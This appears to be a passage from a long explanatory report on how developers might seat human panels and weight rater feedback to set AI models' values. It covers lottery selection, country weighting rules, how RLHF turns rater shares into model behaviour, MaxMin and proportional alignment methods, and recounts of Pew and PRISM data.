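The briefing is a more likely explanation. A committee of nine experts decided to concentrate on what people could do within five years, which sidelined proposals to shrink rich economies. Members' discussions largely left out the same positions as the committee's meetings. Many members also saw the facilitators as teachers and the recorded expert talks as the most important source of knowledge. An AI developer that writes its own panel's briefing would have similar influence, regardless of who sat on the panel.

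Organisers can choose witnesses for the range of their arguments while still choosing members by lottery. Recruiting members for their arguments would require somebody to decide which arguments deserve a vote, which is the kind of discretion a lottery is meant to remove. Choosing members by argument makes more sense when the panel's role is to provide evidence, for example when a developer is looking for objections to a draft rule, because one person with an unusual objection is then more useful than ten typical citizens.

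### How far does discussion move opinions?

The Global Assembly gives only indirect evidence about what selection by lottery adds. In surveys that Mellier and Wilson report, the share of members who felt they had "a great deal of influence" over the climate and ecological crisis rose by 17.6 percentage points. The share who said they very much understood other people's perspectives and concerns rose from 28% to 60%. Members also became more pessimistic after watching the Glasgow conference.

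These answers describe how members saw themselves and one another, not how many changed their minds about a policy. Curato and colleagues found that members learned a lot but deliberated less, often treating one another as classmates rather than as people whose ideas they could challenge. If opinions did change, the experts may have influenced them more than the other members did.

A better test would ask panel members the same policy questions before and after they meet, and ask a second random group that never meets at the same two times. Suppose support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% on the panel and from 50% to 55% in the second group. The estimated effect of the briefing and discussion would be about seven points, but with only 100 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap that small. Meta's before-and-after polls used samples several times larger.

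If discussion hardly changes people's views, a developer can save money by surveying a larger sample instead. But if it changes them a lot, the briefing and the mix of people at each table may influence the verdict as much as the division of seats does.

### Extra chances for those most affected

The 2021 lottery drew no points in the Pacific islands, the Bahamas, Haiti or Puerto Rico, which are among the places that climate change affects most. A politician from the Cook Islands took part, but only as a witness. Curato and colleagues suggest that future organisers consider giving the most say to the people most deeply affected, instead of relying on population density alone.

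The organisers of the next world assembly adopted a mild version. They had planned to seat 300 people, as Democracy Without Borders reported in 2024, but settled on 105. The lottery of locations, held in September 2025, gave everyone in the world a "near-equal chance", according to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, subject to caps on countries and UN regions, a minimum of 60 countries and slightly more seats for the most climate-vulnerable countries. Local partners again found candidates, and a second lottery picked one for each place. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that the members met online for 42 hours in early 2026 to discuss food and climate, and that organisers shared the members' 22 calls to action that June.

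Giving a small group extra chances only slightly reduces everyone else's. If 5% of the world's people live in vulnerable places and get twice everyone else's chance, they can expect 9.5% of the seats, and everyone else's chance falls by about 5%. Caps on large countries can reduce their residents' chances far more. India's population would give it about 19 of 105 seats. A hypothetical cap of 10 would leave each Indian with about half the average chance, which is hard to describe as near-equal.

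A small random panel can miss a minority, even if the minority's members get extra chances of selection. A group that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of having nobody on a random panel of 100. Doubling its members' chances of selection cuts that risk to about 14%, and only a reserved seat removes it. Drawing a new panel each year also helps, because the chance of missing the group five years in a row is below 1%, but it doesn't help with a decision the first panel has already made.

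People who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once are especially easy to miss. An EU-funded project, described in CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026), urges the EU to plan assemblies around such overlaps. Giving individuals fairer chances of selection doesn't solve this by itself. When Flanigan and colleagues checked combinations of a few traits in their largest pool, LEXIMIN and the older method represented those combinations about equally well.

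### Plans for assemblies on AI

Local governments have begun to select residents by lottery to advise on AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends to discuss how the county should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, call for a global citizens' assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that AI companies and governments would accept a slowdown if they could trust their rivals to keep to it, and that this trust requires inspections and a witness whom every side finds credible. In their view, a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments could be that witness, but evaluators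 engaged by the companies could not.

A lottery suits a panel meant to serve as a credible witness because neither the American nor the Chinese government could choose the members. But credibility is a different goal from giving every person an equal chance of selection. A lottery weighted by population would give about 17 of 100 seats to people in China and four to people in the United States. American officials might not trust that panel, even if the draw were fair. Equal numbers from rival powers might reassure them more, but someone in the United States would then be about four times as likely to be selected as someone in China.

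Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a three-stage plan. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people within months. Participants would then discuss the results online. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global one, which could amend or replace the earlier drafts. Landemore gives no rule for dividing the global assembly's seats. An earlier version, in Fortune (2023), had the UN commission the process and put former assembly members on its governing body, balanced between the Global North and South.

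The first stage would reach people who use chatbots, not a random sample. Landemore concedes that its legitimacy would be limited, but points out that many early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. In the United States that correction took more than 130 years, so much of the plan's legitimacy depends on whether the later stages happen.

The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign by research and civil-society organisations, wants to connect public discussions with UN talks on AI. Davies summarises the campaign's July 2026 white paper in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. Under the proposal, local groups would hold community assemblies, and the bodies that govern AI would create "docking points" where officials have to consider the public's conclusions. Davies also asks funders to support deliberation across borders, but doesn't specify who would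 get a seat.

In 2021 anyone could organise a community assembly, and 1,300 people from at least 41 countries took part, so members largely selected themselves. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had already listed sortition among the options for public participation in AI governance. The Iswe Foundation, which helped run both world assemblies, contributed to the white paper, so a lottery of locations is a plausible model for a central assembly. Self-selected local meetings can bring in arguments and experiences that a panel of 100 would miss, but they are a poor basis for counting votes because a well-organised group can hold as many meetings as it likes.

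DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, objects that no public authority could enforce a global assembly's conclusions, and prefers local, regional and EU assemblies. This is a serious problem for an assembly that addresses governments, but an AI company controls its own models, so it could bind itself to a panel's decisions without a world authority to enforce them.

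## How do seats turn into influence over a model?

A citizens' assembly makes recommendations, which a company can accept or reject. Raters usually produce only comparisons, so their seats affect the model only through how training uses them. Two countries with the same number of seats can therefore have very different influence.

### One rater, one voice

Pooled training, as described earlier, minimises a weighted sum of errors. Each error is small if the scores already favour the rater's choice:

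error on one comparison = −ln(probability that the reward model gives to the rater's choice)

Grouped by rater, the sum is:

total error = sum over raters i and their comparisons j of (wᵢ × errorᵢⱼ)

If every comparison has a weight of 1, a rater's total weight is the number of comparisons they made. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse a similar sum over comparisons and assume for simplicity that every rater makes the same number of them.

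In real datasets, some raters contribute far more than others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. The median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. If their conversations were equally long, the busiest rater counts almost ten times as much as the median one. In Anthropic's early data, 28 of the 115 raters supplied most of the comparisons.

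The correction, which Sana and colleagues used in their sortition experiment, is to divide each rater's weight by their number of comparisons, nᵢ:

wᵢ = 1 / nᵢ

Every rater then has a total weight of 1. Suppose ten raters from Small make 60 comparisons each, while ten from Middle make 20 each. Small has half the seats but would have 75% of the weight without the correction, which gives each country half. A developer who wants to weight countries by population can replace the 1 with each rater's intended weight.

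The correction magnifies careless answers from people who make few comparisons. Someone who makes only two puts half their weight on each, so one careless click counts as much as 125 comparisons by a rater who makes 250. Asking everyone for the same number of comparisons avoids this, and setting a minimum reduces it. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of 1,850 raters, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, who each completed at least ten conversations.

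Dividing by comparisons doesn't change how many raters each country has. India supplied a third of the Community Alignment raters. An equal-state rule would have given it a fifth of the seats, and a population rule about two thirds.

### When a small shift reverses the answer

A group's influence needn't match its size, even when each person has equal weight. Suppose raters compare two answers to the question about the job abroad. One group always picks answer B, which focuses on duties to parents, and everyone else picks answer A, which encourages the user to go. If the group holds a share s of the weight, the reward model minimizes total error by giving B a probability of s. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that, more generally, the reward model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares.

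The next step largely erases the proportions, because reinforcement learning favours the answer with the higher score. Without constraints, the model always gives A when s is below 50% and B when s is above 50%. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use a near tie like this to show how a tiny change in support can reverse a model's behaviour.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which softens the jump. The best the model can then do is:

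odds of B over A = starting odds × (s / (1 − s))^(1/penalty)

The table shows how often the trained model gives answer B if the starting model gives each answer half the time.

| Group's share of the weight | No penalty | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0.0001% | 20% |
| 35% | 0% | 0.2% | 35% |
| 48% | 0% | 31% | 48% |
| 52% | 100% | 69% | 52% |

With a small penalty or none, raising the group's share from 20% to 35% changes almost nothing, while raising it from 48% to 52% reverses the model's usual answer. A penalty of 1 preserves the proportions, but if 90% of raters reject an answer, the model still gives it one time in ten.

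The result also depends on how often the starting model gives each answer. If it gives A nine times as often as B and the penalty is 0.1, the group needs about 55.5% of the weight, rather than 50%, to make B as likely as A.

An experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues fits this pattern, with one group losing most of its influence over a reward model once it was outnumbered two to one. They used GPT-4 to imitate two groups of raters with different tastes and trained one reward model on both. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. Accuracy for the second group fell to 49%, about the same as guessing, when the first group was twice as large, and to 42% when it was ten times as large.

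Real groups are rarely unanimous, so the tipping point is often somewhere other than 50%. If a share p of the group and a share q of everyone else choose B, and p is larger than q, B wins once the group's share of the weight exceeds:

(50% − q) / (p − q)

If 70% of the group and 45% of everyone else choose B, the group needs only 20% of the weight to bring B to 50%. This threshold differs for each prompt, so a modest change in how a developer divides seats will mainly affect questions where the panel was already nearly tied.

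### Three answers and the Borda count

With more than two answers, standard preference training may not rank highest the one that most raters put first. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any pair and a reward model that can assign any scores.

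Suppose answer C helps the user weigh the job against their parents' wishes. Of 100 equally weighted raters, 55 rank the answers A, C, B and 45 rank them C, B, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 0% | 22.5% |
| C | 45% | 100% | – | 72.5% |

Training favours C, although 55 of the 100 raters prefer A. That may be a good outcome, since nobody ranks C last, but C wins only because B is also an option. If raters compared only A and C, A's supporters would need just over half the weight to win. With B included, they need more than two thirds, even though B is nobody's first choice. Adding a second, almost identical version of B raises the threshold to three quarters.

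A developer can therefore shift power between groups without reallocating any seats. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that near-duplicate answers can significantly change the scores that standard RLHF learns. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

The Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If A's 55 supporters pretend to prefer B to C, C's count falls to 45% and A wins. A single rater rarely knows enough about the other raters to try this, but an organised delegation might know enough.

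Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts students who need the money. If low-income students made up 20% of the raters, each would need more than four times the weight of a richer student to reverse the result.

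Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always work out from comparisons alone which answer gives people the most satisfaction on average, but some methods have a better worst case than others. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang studied Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes. If people almost always choose the answer they like better, NLHF's worst case delivers about twice as large a share of the best achievable average satisfaction as standard RLHF's worst case does. NLHF still favours the majority when there are only two answers, so it doesn't remove the tipping point.

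### Answers in proportion to their supporters

Kim and colleagues propose population-proportional alignment, which makes a model vary its answers roughly in proportion to their support. They measure it with a number α between 0 and 1:

πₖ / wₖ ≥ α for every answer k that someone ranks first

Here wₖ is the share of raters who rank answer k first, and πₖ is how often the model gives it. If α is 1, the model gives each answer exactly as often as its share of supporters. If α is 0.5, the model gives each answer at least half that often.

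Comparisons don't reveal everyone's first choice, so the method uses an upper limit. If only 40% of raters prefer A to C, no more than 40% can rank A first. The method finds each answer's worst head-to-head result, uᵢ, and sets:

πᵢ = uᵢ / (sum of all u)

This guarantees an α of at least 1 divided by the sum of all u. In the example with 55 and 45 raters, the worst results are 55% for A, 45% for C and 0% for B. These add up to 100%, so the model gives A 55% of the time and C 45% of the time, exactly in proportion to the number of raters.

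The match is looser when opinion splits three ways. Suppose 40 raters rank the answers A, C, B; 35 rank them B, C, A; and 25 rank them C, A, B.

| Answer | Ranked first by | Worst head-to-head result | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 35% | 35% | 26% |
| C | 25% | 60% | 44% |

The worst results add up to 135%, so α is 0.74. A and B each get 74% of their due, while C gets more than its due because it does well in every pairing.

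The guarantee can be weak when there are many possible answers. Kim and colleagues proved that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2 divided by the number of answers, which is 0.2 for ten answers. Proportionality also conflicts with always choosing an answer that beats every other in majority votes, but it does limit manipulation. A group with 30% of the raters can't push its favourite above 65% by lying.

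The method reached an α of 0.49 on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, whereas RLHF and NLHF both scored 0. The tradeoff was that people preferred its recommendation to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. The gains were less consistent with language models. α was 0.50 for the style of answers, compared with 0.38 under DPO, but 0.14 for their level of expertise, compared with 0.13.

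Varying the answer can also mean that fewer people get the one they want. If 55% of users favour A and 45% favour C, a model that always gives A satisfies 55% of them, while one that gives A and C in those proportions satisfies 50.5% on average, because it often gives each group the other's answer. Proportional answers make sense when both answers are acceptable and the aim is to keep a minority's view in circulation, but less sense when the minority favours a false claim, such as one about a vaccine.

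### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' solution, MaxMin-RLHF, was an early attempt to stop majorities from deciding everything. It groups raters by their choices and trains a separate reward model for each group. At each training step, it finds the group that the model serves worst and adjusts the model in that group's favour.

In one test with simulated raters, the second group preferred the MaxMin-trained model's answers to the starting model's 60% of the time. With ordinary RLHF, the second group's figure was 45% when the first group was ten times as large. The first group's figure was also slightly higher with MaxMin, at 57.5% compared with 55% for ordinary RLHF.

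A group's number of seats has no direct effect on its weight in MaxMin, so the method treats groups much as an equal-state rule treats countries. This can leave everyone else much worse off. Suppose a group with 90% of the raters scores one answer 9 and another 5, while the remaining 10% score them 3 and 4. MaxMin chooses the second answer, so the large group loses four points and the small group gains one. The scores may not be comparable, because pairwise choices show only the gaps between answers, not where each group's scale starts.

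Seats still matter under MaxMin because they supply data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated an experiment in which most people wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before MaxMin served both groups about equally well. With less, its reward model was too inaccurate. Their method learns what the groups have in common from everyone's comparisons and learns the differences from each group's own data. It improved win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin. *APPA* (2026) describes giving every group some weight at every step instead of optimizing only for the worst-off group.

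### Models that users can steer

A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) considers a model that can use a person's custom instructions, settings or stored memory. In its simplest example, half the users want one answer and half want another. Any single default, including a random mix, satisfies half of them on average, while a model with information about which answer each user wants can satisfy everyone.

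One method trains a single model for many groups. The groups can overlap, so a user can count as both young and religious. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93% of the satisfaction it would have had from its best fixed choice, compared with 78% under Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF).

For a steerable model, seats determine how accurately the model represents each group, not which group's views prevail. That accuracy depends mainly on how many of the group's members take part, so there is a good case for recruiting similar numbers from each group, even if their populations differ greatly.

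Steering doesn't help if the available information doesn't show what a user wants, and a wrong guess could mean treating someone as a stereotype of their country or religion. New users still need a default. Steering also can't settle questions where the answer affects other people, such as whether a chatbot should help write a misleading political advertisement.

### Choosing from a narrow menu

All these methods learn from panelists' choices among answers that someone else, usually a language model, has written. For example, a user might write that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the answers the panel can choose from are secular, a panel full of believers can't teach the model to offer a religious one.

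Zhang and colleagues found that menus are often this narrow. They asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the five countries, to choose among answers to everyday chatbot requests. The answers expressed different values, measured on two scales. One ran from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to self-expression. The researchers then scored answers by 21 language models on the same scales.

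People in every country differed widely, but the models' English answers clustered around secular and self-expressive values and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. In one case, a procrastinating user asked to chat, and all four of GPT-4o's answers began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

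The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. It excludes every case in which a participant chose the ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model, one of the four options. Americans chose that answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so the usual style suited many people, though Americans more than Indians.

Adding more models hardly helped. The researchers took prompts from PRISM and used GPT-4o to pick the more traditional answer in each pair. They then trained a Llama model on those picks with DPO and measured how often its answers were more traditional than before.

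| Source of the answers | More traditional than before |
|---|---|
| One model, answering repeatedly | 50% |
| 21 different models | 53% |
| One model asked for four answers with diverse values | 82% |

A result of 50% means training had no effect. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so the test shows whether a model can learn a preference, not whether religious people would like what it learned. Still, giving one extra instruction to the model that wrote the menu had a much larger effect than adding 20 models.

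Community Alignment uses this approach. Its raters first chose among three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary one, then among four varied answers in later turns. Recruitment remained uneven. Raters needed some English to read the instructions, 69% of those in India were men, and many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software.

For everyday requests, the survey found large differences on the two value scales within each country but little difference between countries. How seats are divided among countries may therefore matter less for such requests than having a varied menu and a mix of people from each country. This may not hold for contested subjects such as abortion or homosexuality, which the everyday requests largely avoided.

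When a model is asked for diverse answers, the values included still depend on the model. Raters could instead write their own answer when none of the options suits them, as participants in the researchers' pilot study could.

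## What changes when the same judgments are counted under different rules?

People in different countries may want similar answers to everyday requests, but they disagree widely about alcohol, abortion and homosexuality. On these subjects, changing only the counting rule can turn a minority into a majority, and published opinion surveys can be used to check how often this happens.

### Ten countries recounted

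*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset for comparing a model's answers with public opinion. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, with the answers people gave in each country.

Pew has since added results to the same survey series. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports what adults in 25 countries thought of nine behaviours in 2025. People could call each one morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The table shows the share who chose "morally unacceptable" for two behaviours in ten countries. The populations of the seven largest countries are 2026 figures from Worldometer,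 and the other three are rounded estimates.

| Country | Population (millions) | Drinking alcohol | Married people having an affair |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 76% | 77% |
| United States | 349 | 16% | 90% |
| Indonesia | 288 | 83% | 92% |
| Nigeria | 242 | 56% | 83% |
| Brazil | 214 | 32% | 77% |
| Mexico | 133 | 39% | 76% |
| Japan | 122 | 9% | 65% |
| Sweden | 11 | 7% | 77% |
| Hungary | 10 | 24% | 64% |
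| Israel | 10 | 28% | 85% |

The recount below is an original calculation from these inputs, not a result that Pew published:

overall share = sum of (country's weight × country's share) / sum of weights

India has 10% of the total weight under the equal-state rule, 28% under the square-root rule and 52% under the population rule. Pew didn't ask Indians about pornography, which leaves eight behaviours.

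| Behaviour | Equal-state rule | Square root | Population rule | US-only panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having an affair | 79% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Using marijuana | 63% | 68% | 72% | 23% |
| Gambling | 54% | 63% | 71% | 29% |
| Having an abortion | 51% | 62% | 66% | 47% |
| Homosexuality | 45% | 53% | 57% | 39% |
| Drinking alcohol | 37% | 49% | 59% | 16% |
| Getting a divorce | 28% | 39% | 49% | 23% |
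| Using contraceptives | 20% | 28% | 35% | 8% |

A clear majority judges drinking alcohol to be wrong under the population rule, but only a clear minority does under the equal-state rule. The majority view on homosexuality also changes. On the other six behaviours, the majority view is the same under both rules, although two of the results are nearly tied. The majority view of a US-only panel differs from that under the population rule on five of the eight behaviours.

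Every rule produces a majority against affairs because a majority in every country disapproves of them. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest national figures, here 64% in Hungary and 92% in Indonesia, so no choice of weights could produce a majority that accepts affairs. Changing how seats are divided between countries can reverse a pooled majority only if some countries are above 50% and others below.

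Sampling noise is too small to explain the main reversal. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed about 1,200 people per country on average. With random samples of that size, chance would move the equal-state figure for alcohol by about one point either way and the population figure by slightly more. Face-to-face surveys visit clusters of households, which could roughly double those margins, but the two figures are 22 points apart. The 49% under the square-root rule, the 51% for abortion and the 49% for divorce are all too close to 50% to tell whether there is a majority.

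Differences in survey method and wording add some uncertainty. Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia and Nigeria, by phone in Japan and mostly online in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) notes that the American version used "morally wrong" instead of "morally unacceptable". Neither difference is likely to explain a 60-point gap between India and the United States.

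The choice of countries matters more. With all 25 countries and rounded populations, disapproval of alcohol is 30% under the equal-state rule, 39% under the square-root rule and 53% under the population rule. The equal-state figure falls partly because ten of the 25 countries are European. The survey doesn't include China, and the population rule's narrow majority now depends on India. That majority would disappear if Pew's figure for India were about seven points too high.

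A two-stage count changes the result again. A majority disapproves of alcohol in only three of the ten countries: India, Indonesia and Nigeria. These three countries lose by seven votes to three if countries vote equally, but have 70% of the weight if votes follow population. Square-root weights give them 52%, whereas the pooled count with the same weights gave 49%. That 52% is enough for a simple majority, but falls short of the threshold of about 68% that Słomczyński and Życzkowski suggest for ten countries.

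Who fills a country's seats can matter as much as how many it gets. In Mexico, Evans and colleagues found that 70% of adults without a secondary education considered marijuana use wrong, compared with 39% of those with one. A panel that filled Mexico's seats only with people who had a secondary education would get the national majority wrong under every rule. Quotas for religion wouldn't make up for missing countries. In Indonesia, 93% of Muslims considered abortion wrong, compared with only a third of Muslims in Israel.

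The recount uses opinions about behaviour, whereas a panel would judge a chatbot's answers. Someone who thinks drinking is wrong may still want a chatbot to say which wine goes with fish. The recount therefore shows where a panel's make-up could matter, but it probably overstates how often it would change an ordinary answer.

### When no way of counting explains the answer

Durmus and colleagues avoided choosing weights by comparing their model with each country separately. For every question, they calculated the share of a country's respondents who chose each option and the probability that the model assigned to it. They measured how similar the two sets of percentages were and averaged the similarity across questions. The answers of the model, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American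 countries. Its raters were mainly North American, but most of its other training text was also in English, so we can't attribute the result to the raters alone.

One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. Among Americans, 41% chose the economy, as did 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians, but the model gave that answer a probability of only 1.35%. Any weighting of those three countries would give at least 41%. Reallocating seats therefore wouldn't by itself fix a model that assigns near certainty to one answer when the public is divided, which is the effect of preference training described in the previous section.

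Telling the model to answer as a Russian didn't reliably help. About 31% of both Russians and Americans said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 74% of the time when asked how someone from Russia would respond. Its answers to questions in Russian were still closer to American opinion than to Russian.

### Who took part in PRISM

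*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records what people thought of particular AI answers, whereas opinion surveys cover issues in the abstract. It remains one of the main public sources that link ratings to detailed profiles of the raters. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who first described themselves and what they wanted from AI. Most then held up to six conversations with a selection of 21 language models. They wrote the opening message themselves, and up to four models answered it. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations.

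The researchers asked each participant for two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. This produced many more conversations about abortion, religion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict than people would probably have started on their own.

Recruitment combined several of the rules compared so far. For the United Kingdom and the United States, the researchers ordered samples of 300 matched to the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere they recruited separately for each country, divided places among world regions and capped each country at 100 participants. Everyone came through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, and had to be fluent in English.

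| Region of birth | Participants | Largest countries |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | – |
| Europe outside the UK | 313 | Spain 19, several others 17 |
| United Kingdom | 292 | – |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | Mexico 69, Chile 63 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 129 | Australia 65, New Zealand 64 |
| Africa | 118 | South Africa 91, Nigeria 19 |
| Asia outside the Middle East | 60 | India, Japan and South Korea, 9 each |
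| Canada | 50 | – |
| Middle East | 50 | Israel 47 |

PRISM could fill its regional quotas only from Prolific's pool. All 6,584 of Prolific's eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa, so "Africa" in PRISM mostly means South Africa. A population rule would give India about 267 of 1,500 seats, but nine PRISM participants were from India, and no participant lived there.

Even the census samples were only roughly representative. After removing some participants to improve the match, Kirk and colleagues had 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US, and some groups were still off by up to about seven percentage points. Even before these removals, the US sample had no Asian women aged 45 to 54. Each further correction shrank the sample, which made chance imbalances on other traits, such as income and politics, more likely.

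### Do regions prefer different models?

Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by counting how often each one beat each of the others, using 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of the three kinds of conversation. They then repeated the ranking for one region at a time. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa.

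Some of this movement is noise. The researchers drew random groups of 100 from all participants and found that the best-liked model often changed from draw to draw, with support spread fairly evenly over the top ten. The Asian group had only 60 members, who would have given each model only about 60 opening ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an average of 60 ratings is uncertain by about six points either way, easily enough to reorder models of similar quality. Comparing 21 models in nine regions also gives 189 chances of a large shift, and a few would look striking even if people in every region had the same tastes.

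The topic of conversation also affected the rankings. Zephyr, an open model, did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Topics differed by group, and here the evidence of real differences is stronger. The researchers tested whether traits such as age, religion and birthplace predicted the choice of topic, and 11% of the effects were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Americans, for instance, raised abortion more often than people from any other region. A model might therefore rank differently in the United States because Americans ask different questions, even if people everywhere would rate the same answer alike.

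A developer would have to show the same answers to people in every region to separate differences in taste from differences in topic. PRISM has a few natural cases of this. In one, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked almost the same question about whether God exists. The researchers found that ratings still differed within such clusters, but groups this small can't show how much of the disagreement is due to religion.

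### Who chooses the model

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens if a small panel chooses one model for everybody. From their US sample they repeatedly drew random panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, along with panels of 100 consisting only of men, only of white people or only of people aged 45 and over. Each panel picked the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers then looked at how the whole sample and people outside the panel's group rated that model.

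Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the whole sample liked less. This is purely noise, because the random panels all came from the same people. The male and mixed panels both had 100 members, so size can't explain why the male panels made worse choices for the whole sample. Men's preferences must have differed enough from everyone else's to change some of the choices.

Panels of 100 white participants appeared to do better than representative panels when the researchers averaged ratings over the whole US sample, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. Suppose 70% of a population is white, and white people rate one model two points higher than another while everyone else rates it three points lower. Choosing that model raises the average by half a point (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5), although 30% of people lose. A panel drawn only from the majority may also identify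 the majority's favourite more reliably, since its members' ratings vary less.

The size of this effect is uncertain because panels of 100 drawn repeatedly from the same 300 or so people overlap a great deal. Repeating the draws shows how much the result depends on which 100 serve, but not whether another 300 Americans would have produced the same pattern. Whatever the exact size of the effect, a developer that judges a panel only by average satisfaction can end up preferring one that excludes a minority.

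No panel could have found a model that was most people's first choice. The most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three random rivals, compared with 25% if all four had been equally good. Its share would have been lower against all 20 rivals at once.

### Larger samples, smaller shifts

A much larger study suggests that some demographic differences are real but smaller than PRISM's largest shifts. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to compare 28 models. Participants sent each message to two anonymous models at once and chose the better one. The researchers, who work for Prolific, weighted the results to match census data. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places.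 The average difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

This average counts moves up and down alike, so chance would push it above zero even if the groups had identical tastes, particularly as many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. If noise affects the three figures about equally, it accounts for at most about 1.3 places of each. In that case, at least half of the difference by age is real, but the differences by ethnicity could be mostly noise. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it went from second to tenth.

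Petrova and colleagues had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each demographic group they recruited, but results from smaller groups can be misleading. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) asked people to judge marketing ideas written by language models, and the rankings were similar for every age group between 25 and 64. The youngest and oldest groups seemed to have different tastes, but they had supplied only 192 and 97 evaluations, and the researchers warned that the difference might be due to chance. If a developer split its panel by age and looked for the group with the most unusual rankings, it would often just find the smallest group.

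Participants also found it hard to tell models apart on values, declaring a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety but in only 10% of comparisons for overall winner. Most of these differences between groups may therefore concern tone and usefulness, which are poor guides to how the groups would divide on a contested moral question.

### Changing the jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for reallocating seats after the raters have finished. The researchers took online comments that thousands of people had rated from 0 to 4 for toxicity, and trained a model to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. The user then specified a jury of 12, for example six women and six men, and the system filled the seats with matching raters and averaged their predicted scores. It repeated this with 100 juries of the same make-up and took the median,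 so that the result depended less on who was drawn. A comment with a score of 1 or more counted as toxic.

Changing two seats on a 12-person jury can reverse its decision. Suppose members of one group would give a comment 1.4 and everyone else would give it 0.8. A jury with three members of the first group averages 0.95, so the comment stays up. With five, it averages 1.05, and the comment counts as toxic. The researchers built a tool that finds the smallest change in a jury's makeup that would reverse the decision on any comment.

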